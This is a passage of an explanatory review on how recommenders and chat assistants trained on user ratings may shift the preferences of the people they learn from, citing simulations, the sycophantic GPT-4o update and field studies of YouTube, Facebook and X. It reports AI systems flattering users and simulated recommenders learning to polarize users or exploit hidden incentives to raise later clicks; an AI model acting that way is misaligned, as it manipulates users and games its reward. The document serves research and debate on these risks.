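# Recommender systems that change user preferences, and what they imply for assistants trained on user ratings

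## How recommenders and assistants learn from people they influence

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that chooses which items to show each user of a service, such as the next video on YouTube or the films on a Netflix home page. Early recommenders helped people sort through the many articles and songs that reached them over email lists in the 1990s. An assistant, such as ChatGPT or Meta AI, is a chatbot that uses a language model to answer questions, give advice and hold conversations.

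Developers of recommenders and assistants log users' clicks, watch time and thumbs-up presses, train a new version on the log, and release it to mostly the same people. But those people have already used the old version for months, and it may have changed what they know about, how they judge, or what they like. If so, the log reflects both what users want and how the product has influenced them. The questions here are how much it reflects each, and whether training on the mixture does harm. The answers depend on the meaning of "preference", which here is what a person would choose from a given set of options, as distinct from what they happened to see or believe.

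### The loop in four steps

The system produces an output. The output affects the person, the person responds, and the response trains the next version of the system.

Suppose a video feed shows a short clip on knife skills on Monday to a man who has never watched cooking videos. Perhaps he finds out that cooking channels can be good, or perhaps he starts to care about cooking. He watches to the end and taps the next video. The platform logs both actions, the next round of training raises its estimate of his interest in cooking, and Tuesday's feed has four cooking videos.

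A woman asks an assistant with a thumbs-up button whether she should leave her job to open a bakery, and it replies with warm encouragement. The reply makes her more confident in the plan, and possibly more convinced that a good answer to such a question is an encouraging one. She presses thumbs-up, and the developer combines her rating with many other users' ratings to train the next version to write answers that are likely to get a thumbs-up. Unlike the man's watch time, which mainly changes his own feed, her rating helps shape a model that strangers will use.

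Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, model this loop as two coupled systems. Each has an internal state, a rule for updating that state from its inputs, and a rule for turning the state into outputs, which become the other system's inputs. In their example of boredom, a viewer's attention span $x$ fades by half at each step and recovers with the quality $q$ of the video, so that $x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + q_t$, and watch time is $q_t x_t$. If every video has quality 1, attention and watch time both settle at 2. If quality drops to 0.5, attention settles at 1 and watch time at 0.5. Halving the quality therefore cuts watch time to a quarter, while a designer who assumed attention was fixed would expect it to fall only to half. A designer could make the same mistake about taste, or any other trait that the system's outputs can change.

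### How the response becomes training

A recommender usually trains on engagement, such as clicks, watch time or return visits. In one common design, each viewer and each video has a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the system predicts interest from how well the two lists match. Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions fit the logged behaviour. As Dean and colleagues point out, this design implicitly treats the viewer's preferences as fixed. When the man in the example comes to like cooking, the next round of training records a higher number for cooking but not what raised it.

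The log is also incomplete, because it records responses only to items that people came across, and a missing click may mean that someone never noticed the video. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes feedback given before a person experiences an item from feedback given afterwards. Clicks and purchases mostly come before, which is why confirmed buyers leave one-star reviews. Ratings come afterwards and should contain more information about what the person liked, unless the recommendation has already influenced the rating.

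Training an assistant requires an extra component, a reward model, because users can't rate every draft answer that training produces. This separate model predicts how people would rate an answer, and developers use its score in place of the rating. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure. The company starts with a language model already trained on a large body of text and fine-tunes it on examples of ideal responses. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer.

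In the usual version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, paid annotators provide the ratings, following written guidelines. User feedback comes instead from the people using the product, so the model learns from the same people it influences. In an April 2025 update, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an additional reward signal. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them at the expense of good advice.

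Meta has published the mechanics in more detail. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, worked with the heart-shaped "Love" reaction that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers assembled a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the response and a label $y$ of 1 (Love) or 0 (none), and they raised the share of Love examples to 10% so that the model had enough to learn from. The reward model outputs a probability $p$ that the response gets a Love, and training minimizes the cross-entropy loss

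$$-\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right],$$

which is small when $p$ is high for the loved responses and low for the rest.

That score then trained the assistant. For each prompt, the assistant wrote four candidate answers, a reward model scored them, and the best one was used to update the assistant, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, were trained on annotators' judgments and kept weights of 0.7 and 0.3 throughout. The weight on Love was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in a moderate version and 0.3 in an aggressive one. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the moderate assistant drew 9.7% more Love reactions than the baseline, and the aggressive one drew 28% more. So past users' reactions changed the product, and later users reacted as the reward model predicted. The test counted reactions to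 messages but did not measure whether the people who left them had changed.

### Myopic and long-horizon optimization

The rule by which a system picks its next output from the history so far is its policy. Myopic optimization trains the policy for the next response only: it maximizes the expected value of $r_t$, the response at time $t$. Long-horizon optimization trains it for the total over many interactions,

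$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_t + \delta r_{t+1} + \delta^2 r_{t+2} + \dots\right],$$

where $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later responses count.

Myopic and long-horizon policies can make different recommendations. Suppose a viewer would watch five minutes of quiz clips today and five more tomorrow. If shown a film about bread instead, he would watch only three minutes today but eight minutes of baking tomorrow. A myopic policy shows the quiz clips because they get more viewing today. A long-horizon policy that counts both days equally shows the film because it leads to eleven minutes of viewing in total, rather than ten. The total includes only minutes, so the policy makes the same choice whether tomorrow's eight minutes result from something he found out or from a new taste.

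Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, describe recommenders as traditionally myopic, with a growing trend toward long-horizon training. That trend continues in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026), which describes a recommender with a learned model that predicts a user's reaction to each item from the items and reactions before it. To make a recommendation, the system samples many possible sequences of items, adds up the predicted feedback along each one with a discount for later steps, and shows the user the first item of the sequence with the highest total. The system can therefore choose an item because it improves the predicted feedback on later items.

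A myopic policy still influences people, but it gets no credit in training for the later effects. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the myopic recommender pushed users' preferences in the same direction as the long-horizon one, but less strongly.

The line between myopic and long-run training is also less clear in practice than in the formulas, because a long-run goal can shape the choice of a short-run signal. Han and colleagues trained on reactions to single messages, which is myopic, but they chose the Love reaction partly because it was associated with users staying. New users whose first-day Love rate was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. OpenAI's first explanation of its April 2025 mistake, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), described a more myopic update, one that "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully account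 for how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

### Exposure, belief and preference

Suppose a woman watched two cooking videos a week in January and ten a week in March, after her feed began recommending them. She may have watched more because the feed showed her more of them (exposure). She may have learned that good ones exist (belief). Or she may now care more about cooking (preference). The viewing log is the same in all three cases, but only the last is an induced preference shift, which is a change in preferences that the system's outputs caused.

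To tell whether a recommender changed only what people saw, or also what they know or like, researchers could randomly assign people to a feed that recommends cooking videos or to one that does not, wait some weeks, and then remove the recommender for everybody. Both groups would then choose from the same page of videos, with cooking no more prominent than anything else. If the recommender had changed only what people saw, the groups would choose alike. If the group that had the cooking feed still picked more cooking, its members' knowledge or taste would have changed. To separate these two, researchers would need to give both groups the same information about which cooking videos are good before they choose. If the difference then disappeared, it was due to beliefs, but if it remained, that would be evidence of a changed preference. The test is still imperfect, because previews that inform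 the unexposed group also expose it to cooking videos.

No study discussed here runs the whole test, but Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, ran much of it on MovieLens, a noncommercial film-recommendation site. For each of about 1,000 users, they randomly split the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings into three sets. They used the first set as a control. Films in the second appeared only in a survey, which showed the title and poster and asked how much the user expected to like the film. Films in the third appeared in the survey and could also appear among the site's top picks. In their preferred comparison, users watched about 1.2% of the control films over six months, and the survey alone raised that by 0.2 percentage points. Recommendation added a further 0.6 to 1.8 points, depending on the films included and the measure of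 watching.

On that comparison, exposure alone does not explain most of the effect. The paper attributes the rest to changes in users' beliefs about the films, and offers some direct evidence. Recommending a film moved users' expected ratings toward the site's prediction when they had been unsure about it, though not on average, and made them more likely to open the film's details page. But the model assumes that each user's taste is fixed and that only the user's knowledge of it can improve, so this design could not detect whether a recommendation had made someone fonder of a kind of film.

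There are psychological reasons to think that taste itself can change. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) start from the mere-exposure effect, in which people tend to like things more as they become familiar. In their model, each item the system shows moves the user's preference a fixed fraction of the way toward that item. With an illustrative fraction of one tenth, ten cooking videos in a row would move a person about 65% of the way from indifference to the taste the videos represent. Curmei and colleagues do not claim that the model fits real platforms. They also review evidence that exposure can reduce enjoyment. In one experiment, listeners' enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between the tenth second and the end of the first minute. People tested too soon after a month of cooking videos might therefore just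 be tired of them.

Two music studies come close to testing people's preferences after the recommender is gone, and both show how hard it is to get a clear answer. In one, *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users’ music genre exploration behavior* (Liang and Willemsen, 2022), more than 300 people used a tool to explore a genre of their choice in four sessions over six weeks. By the end, their most-played tracks on Spotify had moved somewhat closer to that genre. But the tool saved its playlists to their Spotify accounts, so they still had the recommended music at hand, and people who choose a genre to explore may already have been moving toward it.

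In *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo, 2022), 110 participants who were not keen on electronic music spent four weeks without recommendations, received a short mix of it every weekday for four weeks, and then had the recommendations taken away for another four. One group heard a different subgenre each day and the other heard only trance. Porcaro and colleagues conclude that diverse recommendations can make listeners more open to the genre. However, both groups received recommendations, so the study compares two kinds of exposure and has no group without any. It also measured openness by asking whether people would listen to an hour of electronic music a month, a week or a day. Someone who had just learned that the genre includes more than techno could well say yes without any change in taste.

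### Three views of the loop

One view is that training on user responses rewards a system for changing its users. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, so a policy that moves people toward the easier ones gets more clicks or better ratings. Training that optimises for long-term reward directly reinforces such a policy.

An opposing view is that recommenders mostly follow what people already want. Audits of real platforms support this view. According to Curmei and colleagues' summary, the audits find that recommendations are more diverse than what people naturally consume, and do not find the strong polarization that theoretical models imply.

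The remaining view is that influence is unavoidable, since any policy will have some effect on what people come to like. On this view, designers should predict how a system would shift people's preferences before they release it, and penalize shifts that differ greatly from changes they have reason to trust.

These views are partly compatible. Carroll and colleagues hold both that the incentive exists and that designers should predict and penalize preference shifts, and an incentive can exist mathematically but have little effect on real people. The main factual disagreement is over how large that effect is. Carroll and colleagues concede that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence occurs in practice, and three years later *Feedback-Driven Gradual Discovery for Expanding Musical Preferences* (2025) still called the evidence on loops that reinforce preferences "mixed and inconclusive".

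The views also differ on whether myopic training protects users enough, whether people's ratings still reflect what they want once the system has influenced them, and whether repeated retraining amplifies or corrects the system's early influence. Penalizing preference shifts also requires deciding which changes in a person are bad, and measurement cannot settle who should decide. It is unclear how well this evidence applies to assistants, because nearly all of it comes from films, music and video feeds, where the system picks from items that other people made, whereas an assistant writes the advice itself.

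## The case that training on user response rewards changing the user

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the best-known version of this argument in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Social media companies, he wrote, typically design their algorithms to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item. Russell argued that an algorithm does this better if it acts to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" than if it just shows people what they already like. His reason was that a platform can feed predictable users items that they are likely to click on. He added that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he counted the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. He repeated the claim in the BBC's Reith Lectures, as New Statesman (2021) reported.

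The passage also drew a sceptical question on the Effective Altruism Forum. In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), the user zdgroff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave this way but doubted that any existing system did. Russell's passage claims both that training on clicks rewards changing people and that deployed recommenders have learned to do it. The evidence for the first claim is much better than the evidence for the second.

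Training on user response rewards changing the user because of a general problem that *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes. Designers give a machine a fixed objective and leave it to find the means, but they can rarely write down everything they care about. An objective that counts clicks, for example, leaves out what happens to the user's tastes.

### When changing the user pays

Suppose a man clicks on 50% of what a feed shows him, because he is sometimes in the mood for news and sometimes for sport, and the system can't tell which. He clicks on political commentary only 40% of the time. But five rounds of commentary would turn him into a keen follower of it who clicks 80% of the time. Over $T$ rounds, a feed that leaves him as he is can expect $0.5T$ clicks. A feed that spends the first five rounds changing him can expect

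$$5 \times 0.4 + 0.8\,(T-5) = 0.8T - 2.$$

Changing him produces fewer clicks than leaving him alone over six rounds (2.8 against 3.0), but more over seven rounds (3.6 against 3.5) or any longer period (22 against 15 over thirty). A myopic system would not show him commentary, because he is less likely to click on it in the current round (40% against 50%). If the rounds go on indefinitely, changing him produces a higher weighted total of clicks when $\delta$, the weight on later responses, is above about 0.76.

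The result also depends on how much the feed can change the man's preferences. If five rounds of commentary raised his click rate only to 55%, the feed would need fifteen rounds to break even.

The system also has to discover that it can change the user. If it learns by trial and error and shows commentary at random in one round out of ten, it will show commentary five times in a row only once in 100,000 attempts on average. Until then, its data will show only that commentary gets fewer clicks. A system with a good model of how people change, or with logs from many users who happened to watch a lot of commentary, could find the strategy much sooner.

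### Hidden incentives in myopic training

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that avoiding the problem with myopic training is harder than it sounds. Auto-induced distributional shift is the paper's term for a change in an algorithm's input data that the algorithm itself causes. A news recommender can cause it by changing who uses the service, for instance if inflammatory articles drive moderate readers away, or by changing what a given reader clicks on. Such shifts can be good, as when a collision alarm changes its own data by preventing collisions. The worry is that a recommender could become more accurate by making its users easier to predict.

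In their terms, an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the system's performance. The incentive is revealed to a learner that would pick up the behaviour with enough training, and hidden from one that never would. In the commentary example, the incentive is present, and myopic training is supposed to keep it hidden.

Krueger and colleagues built two small tasks, which they call unit tests, to check whether a learner's incentive to change its future data stays hidden. In one, the learner guesses two random numbers centred on zero, so its best guess is zero for each. But if it guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. The high guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now and reduces the error later.

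The other task is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the reward by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. Always cooperating earns 0 points per round, and never cooperating earns −0.5. Cooperation corresponds to the five rounds of commentary. A myopic learner, which is trained only for the current reward, should never cooperate, so it fails the test if it does.

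Ordinary learners passed both tests almost every time. Many failed when the researchers added population-based training, a method that trains many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner was still myopic, but one that usually cooperated was already benefiting from its earlier moves when the method compared them, so the method could favour it. Failures were more common with large populations and frequent comparisons. They also appeared when the researchers replaced the copying with an outer training loop that maximized total reward over the last several rounds.

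Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much each action earns, failed even without an outer loop. Because the learner mostly repeated its previous move, cooperation usually followed cooperation and earned 0, while defection usually followed defection and earned −0.5. This made the estimates for the two actions about equal, and in 10 of 30 runs the learner mostly cooperated. The failure occurred only when the researchers chose a particular starting state and gave the learner an invented first memory.

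The researchers then simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users always become more interested in the topics they see. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner and changed users' interests earlier and more. Some of that extra change could come from greater accuracy, so Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders at the same accuracy. Population-based training still changed users more when accuracy was above 60%, but changed them less when it was below, which suggests that only fairly capable recommenders responded to the incentive.

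A proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. If a learner accepts less reward now to increase later reward, a different learner receives the increase. Swapping reduced failures in the unit tests to nearly the level of ordinary learners, except in some runs with small populations and very frequent comparisons. It did not reduce the shift in the news simulation, where the copies of the user population became so different that a recommender suited to one no longer suited the next.

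These results matter for real products because companies also select among versions. A team may train every version on the next click and then keep the one that retains the most users. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, warn that this loop of retraining and tuning could favour long-term manipulation even when each round of training is short-term. It is unclear how strong that pressure is. In the prisoner's dilemma test, population-based training needed large populations and frequent comparisons to produce much cooperation, and a company that compares a handful of versions every few weeks selects far more weakly.

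### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, study recommenders that do train for the long run. They use a causal influence diagram, a graph whose nodes represent the system's decisions, relevant facts about the world, and rewards, and whose arrows run from causes to effects. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, had shown how to identify a system's possible incentives from such a graph. The system can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward.

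The designers of a recommender intend one causal chain, from the recommendation to the logged click to the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that the log leaves out an important factor, the user's interests. In their example, two students, Alice and Bob, have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice cares about politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. Their logs are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. A causal diagram of the system therefore needs a node for the user's interests. Since reading can change those interests, there is a second chain, from the recommendation to the user's later interests, then to later clicks and rewards.

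They call a recommender's use of this chain user tampering, and they define it in two stages. Tampering is learnable if the system can raise its expected reward by influencing the user's hidden interests. A recommender exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, its trained policy makes a different recommendation than it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations had no effect on later preferences. A system might never exploit learnable tampering, for example because its training was too short.

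The definition of exploitation suits simulations, where researchers can switch off the effect of recommendations on preferences, which no one can do with real users. The definition is also broad. A recommender that kept checking whether its users' tastes had changed could behave differently from one trained where recommendations never changed them. It would then count as exploiting tampering even if it did nothing to cause the change.

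Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a recommender by Q-learning on five simulated users to see whether it would exploit tampering. It made 30 recommendations to each user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. Whenever a partisan user sees an article from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on their own side's articles goes up on average, to a maximum of 75%. This rule simplifies a research finding that exposure to opposing views on social media made people more polarized.

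For roughly the first quarter of the session, the recommender showed left-wing users left-wing and centrist articles, and their responses identified what kind of user it had. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked on. It then showed mainly left-wing articles until the end. The arithmetic is similar to that of the commentary example. Each right-wing article loses about 0.3 expected clicks from the strong-left user, but if his click rate reaches the maximum, every later left-wing article gets 0.35 more than it would have at the start. Right-wing users saw the same pattern with left and right swapped. The centrist, whom recommendations could not polarize in this simulation, saw what he already liked. The same three phases appeared with partisan users who had not been part of the training.

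A much cruder policy collected about as many clicks. It recommended at random for the first ten rounds, then stayed with whichever source had the best click rate. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this more worrying, because training kept arriving at the polarizing strategy even though a less manipulative one did about as well. But ten random recommendations include about three from the opposing side, so the crude policy also polarized its users somewhat, and the comparison doesn't show how much the recommender gained by tampering.

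It is also uncertain whether a commercial system would find the strategy. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the basic form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy. The large neural network versions that companies use have no such guarantee and might learn a harmless policy instead.

### From simulations to deployed products

In all these experiments, the researchers wrote the rule by which recommendations change people. The results support the claim that if people can be changed in ways that increase later reward, and training optimizes for reward far enough into the future, then training rewards changing them. The simulations can't show how much real people can be changed.

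In the forum post, zdgroff doubted that the gains would be large enough to matter. Changing people is hard, so the benefit might be lost in the noise, or be tiny compared with the benefit of showing people what they already like. The noise is less of an obstacle for a large platform. In the weaker version of the commentary example, the man's click rate rises only to 55%. The feed gains 0.75 clicks over thirty rounds, while chance alone makes a user's total vary by nearly three. Nobody could see that gain in one person, but comparing groups of a few hundred users each would probably detect it. Finding the right five rounds among all the sequences a platform could show is harder.

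The post also points out that introducing someone to a new YouTube channel can make their later clicks easier to predict without changing what they want. The simulations can't distinguish a change in what users know from a change in what they want. Kasirzadeh and Evans say they use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, and Krueger and colleagues represent each simulated reader's interest in a topic with a single number. So even if a real recommender had learned to raise later clicks by influencing its users, it might be doing so mostly by changing what they know rather than what they want.

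There is little evidence on whether deployed systems have this incentive. A Facebook experiment mentioned in the forum discussion used long-horizon training to decide when to send notifications, but it was unclear whether a myopic method would have done as well. Carroll, Chan and colleagues reported that by 2023, YouTube, Meta and other platforms seemed to be considering a move to long-term metrics and more powerful reinforcement learning. One of the original reasons was to reduce clickbait, which does well on immediate clicks. The same change would also let training reward ways of influencing people that take longer to improve the metrics.

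The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that no deployed system tampers with its users. Most platforms keep their recommenders secret, and even Twitter had published only parts of its algorithm, without the trained models an auditor would need. A company that discovered manipulation in its own product would have good reason not to publicize it.

### Cutting the path through the user

If the incentive runs through the user's preferences, a designer could try to remove that path and keep the rest of long-horizon training. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) show how in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call a part of the world delicate if its good states are hard to specify and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. Preferences are their main example. They want to remove any incentive for the system to influence preferences, instead of writing a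 reward for the right ones.

Ordinary training looks for the action $a$ with the highest expected total reward $U(a, Z_a)$, where $Z_a$ stands for the way the user's preferences develop after that action. The path-specific objective replaces this with

$$U(a, Z_{\bar a}),$$

where $\bar a$ is a default action. The system gets credit for the clicks it would have received if the user's preferences had developed as they would under the default.

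In the commentary example, suppose that under the default the man's tastes stay as they are. The five rounds of commentary still count for 2 clicks, but each later round counts for only 0.5, even though the real man would click 80% of the time. At every horizon $T$, changing him gives a total of $0.5T - 0.5$, which is less than the $0.5T$ from leaving his tastes alone.

Designers have to choose the default. Farquhar and colleagues consider the most principled option to be simulating how preferences would develop under a policy the designer trusts. A simpler option is to assume a rule for how preferences change naturally, and the simplest is to hold them fixed.

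A system with this objective can still respond to changes it didn't aim to cause. In a toy task, an agent can reach an ice cream by a long path for 1 point or a short path for 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An agent with the ordinary objective pushes the person into a river. An agent with the path-specific objective takes the long path, because its training scores the short path as if the person were still there. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path. Similarly, a recommender could serve an interest in politics that a user picked up elsewhere. This partly answers Kasirzadeh and Evans, who worry that a system tied to an old model of a user's preferences would keep ignoring the new interest.

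The larger difficulty is calculating the objective. Experiments on real users can't measure it beyond a single step. A researcher would need to see how the man would respond after five rounds of commentary if the commentary hadn't changed his tastes, which no one can observe. Designers therefore need a simulator or strong assumptions about how people change. They also need some way to observe preferences, which the click log doesn't record.

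Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation. All three kinds of default slowed the drift in users' interests, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time, but none stopped it. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. An accurate recommender caused more because it repeatedly showed them the same topics.

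### Drift without an incentive

That result supports the reply to Russell that recommendations can change people for the worse even when nothing in training rewards the change. Suppose the articles a man finds most interesting today also happen to radicalize him. Even a myopic recommender will show them to him, because he clicks on them. Removing the incentive to change users makes a system safe only if incidental influence is unlikely to do harm, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They think political beliefs might be stable in this sense, since people already withstand influence from many directions, but they admit that stability is hard to prove.

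Carroll, Chan and colleagues argue that an incentive to manipulate is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. A system may fail to find a manipulative strategy that would increase its reward, and a language model may manipulate people because it imitates manipulative human writing. They still expect training incentives to account for a significant share of the manipulation that systems learn in practice.

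So a platform whose users grow more extreme is not, by itself, evidence for Russell's claim. A better test would give some users a long-horizon recommender and similar users a myopic one that predicts their next click equally well. If the long-horizon recommender changed its users more, in directions that raised later clicks, that would suggest the incentive caused the extra change. A path-specific objective might then remove the extra change, but it would not remove the change that both recommenders caused.

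## The case that recommenders mostly follow what users already want

The field studies discussed here examine how much recommenders on real platforms change people, and several of the research teams have concluded that they do not change people very much. None of the studies compares a long-horizon recommender with an equally accurate myopic one, so none directly tests whether training rewards changing users.

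People who hold this view usually give a demand-side explanation. Users come to a platform with tastes and opinions they formed mostly elsewhere, creators make videos and posts to suit them, and the recommender helps users and creators find each other. On this account, a man who watches far-right videos on YouTube does so because he wants to, and he would find them somewhere even if YouTube stopped recommending them.

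Studies that followed real users for months fit this account. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, review earlier work in which people's consumption of radical videos on YouTube did not rise on average, either over time or during a viewing session. People who watched many of these videos also tended to consume a lot of radical content elsewhere. When Parler, a social network popular with the American right, shut down, its users moved to other sources, and overall consumption of conspiratorial content barely changed. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, add that viewers often reach political videos through links on other sites, and that people who watch extreme channels tend to subscribe to them.

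But a subscriber may have first found the channel through a recommendation. A viewing log also can't show what people would have watched on YouTube without recommendations.

### Bots that copy real viewers

Hosseinmardi and colleagues built what they call counterfactual bots to estimate what YouTube's recommender adds to a person's own choices. The market-research company Nielsen had recorded the desktop browsing of nearly 88,000 Americans in 2021 and 2022. From this panel, the researchers picked 125 viewing histories, 93 of them from people whose news viewing was mostly far-right. Such histories made up about 1% of the sample, so a random draw would have contained almost none.

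For each history, four bots logged in to YouTube and watched the same 60 videos, which gave the recommender the same information about all four. One bot then watched the 60 videos that the real person had watched next, while the other three chose from YouTube's recommendations. One of these always took the top video in the sidebar, another picked at random from the sidebar, and the third picked at random from the homepage.

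On average, the bots that followed the recommender watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the bot that copied the person. The gap was small for centrists and grew by 0.002 to 0.003 with each extra far-right video in the shared history. The partisanship scale had a standard deviation of 0.08, so thirty extra far-right videos would widen the gap by about one standard deviation.

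The recommender also adjusted when viewers changed what they watched. In a second experiment, bots watched 30 or 120 videos from a far-right user's history and then switched to a centrist's. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos of the switch, whether the bots had first watched 30 videos or 120. The homepage still showed a few after 90 videos, and it adjusted more slowly after the longer history.

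Other audits have been less favourable to YouTube. According to Liu and colleagues, Haroon and colleagues ran one with 100,000 automated accounts and concluded that the recommender directs right-wing users to ideologically extreme content, although the videos became only slightly more extreme as the accounts followed its recommendations. Audits of this kind have no matching account that copies a real person's next choices, so they can't show whether that person would have watched milder or more extreme videos without the recommender.

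The counterfactual bots solve that problem but have a larger one. They can't show whether the recommender changed a user's tastes, because they have no tastes to change. Hosseinmardi and colleagues treat the gap between the copying bot and the others as the user's own preference. But the real user chose those videos while using YouTube, partly from its recommendations, and perhaps after years of earlier ones. If the recommender had helped turn him into a keen viewer of far-right channels in 2018, this design would count the result as his own preference.

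A bot that picks recommendations at random also behaves differently from a person. If one video in ten on the homepage is far-right, the bot watches mostly other things, but a committed viewer can pick the far-right one each time. The recommender would look moderate on average and still supply everything that viewer watched.

YouTube changed its recommender in 2019 and claimed to have cut watch time of "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50 to 70%. Hosseinmardi and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to the period after that change, and earlier critics may have been right about the earlier system. The bots also compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, and the histories came only from desktop computers.

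### Slanted recommendations and political opinions

Liu and colleagues studied people instead of bots, using a website they built to resemble YouTube and filled with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of their four experiments, participants saw a starting video and then chose each next one from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. A balanced recommender offered two videos on the same side of the issue as the last one and two on the other side, while a slanted recommender offered three on the same side and one on the other. Participants answered questions about their opinions on the issue a week before the session and again right after it.

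The slant raised the share of liberal videos chosen by 6 percentage points among liberals and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives. If everyone had clicked at random, the slanted menu would have moved the share by about 12 points, so these shifts could have happened without any change in what people wanted.

The slanted recommender had little effect on opinions. The researchers scored opinions from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and each experiment had enough participants to reliably detect shifts as small as 0.02 to 0.04. Most comparisons showed no significant shift. The exceptions came from one of the minimum-wage experiments, where the slanted recommender made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and made moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative.

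The small effect on opinions is less surprising given how little the slant changed what people watched. Over four choices, a shift of 6 to 12 percentage points is a quarter to a half of one video. The starting video was a stronger treatment. With the slanted recommender, moderates who began with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who began with a liberal one. So the questionnaire could detect persuasion, and a recommender that changed viewing more might have changed opinions more.

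The fourth experiment addresses part of this objection. Participants could not choose what to watch. They saw a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage, which either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The escalating sequence had no detectable effect on opinions compared with the steady one. Almost 90% of participants said they had learned something, with no detectable difference between the two sequences.

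The four experiments had 8,883 participants in total. Sessions with a choice of videos lasted 23 minutes on average. The median exposure was 101 seconds in the comparable experiments that Liu and colleagues reviewed, which covered a decade in the same journal. They also made the recommendations more slanted than YouTube's own, so their result, unlike the bot study's, does not depend on how YouTube behaved after 2019. The result is good evidence against the idea that a slanted feed quickly radicalizes most of its users. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects of months or years of viewing, or effects on a small group of vulnerable people.

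Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, ran a longer test on real platforms with Meta's cooperation. During the 2020 US election, they replaced the algorithmic feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Still, the researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes.

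Two related experiments on Facebook had similar results. Showing people less content from politically like-minded sources did not change their attitudes, and neither did showing them fewer reshared posts, according to *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, a Niskanen Center interview with Guess.

All participants in the chronological-feed experiment had used the algorithmic feed beforehand. Switching it off would have shown no effect either if the feed had never changed their views or if it had already changed them and the changes had lasted. To tell these two cases apart, researchers needed people who had not been using the algorithmic feed.

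### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X let users choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed the latest posts from accounts they followed. The algorithmic feed, the default, reordered those posts and added posts from other accounts. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. X took no part in the study.

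The researchers ran two experiments. They switched the algorithm on for about half of the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, and off for about half of the 3,759 who had been using the algorithmic feed.

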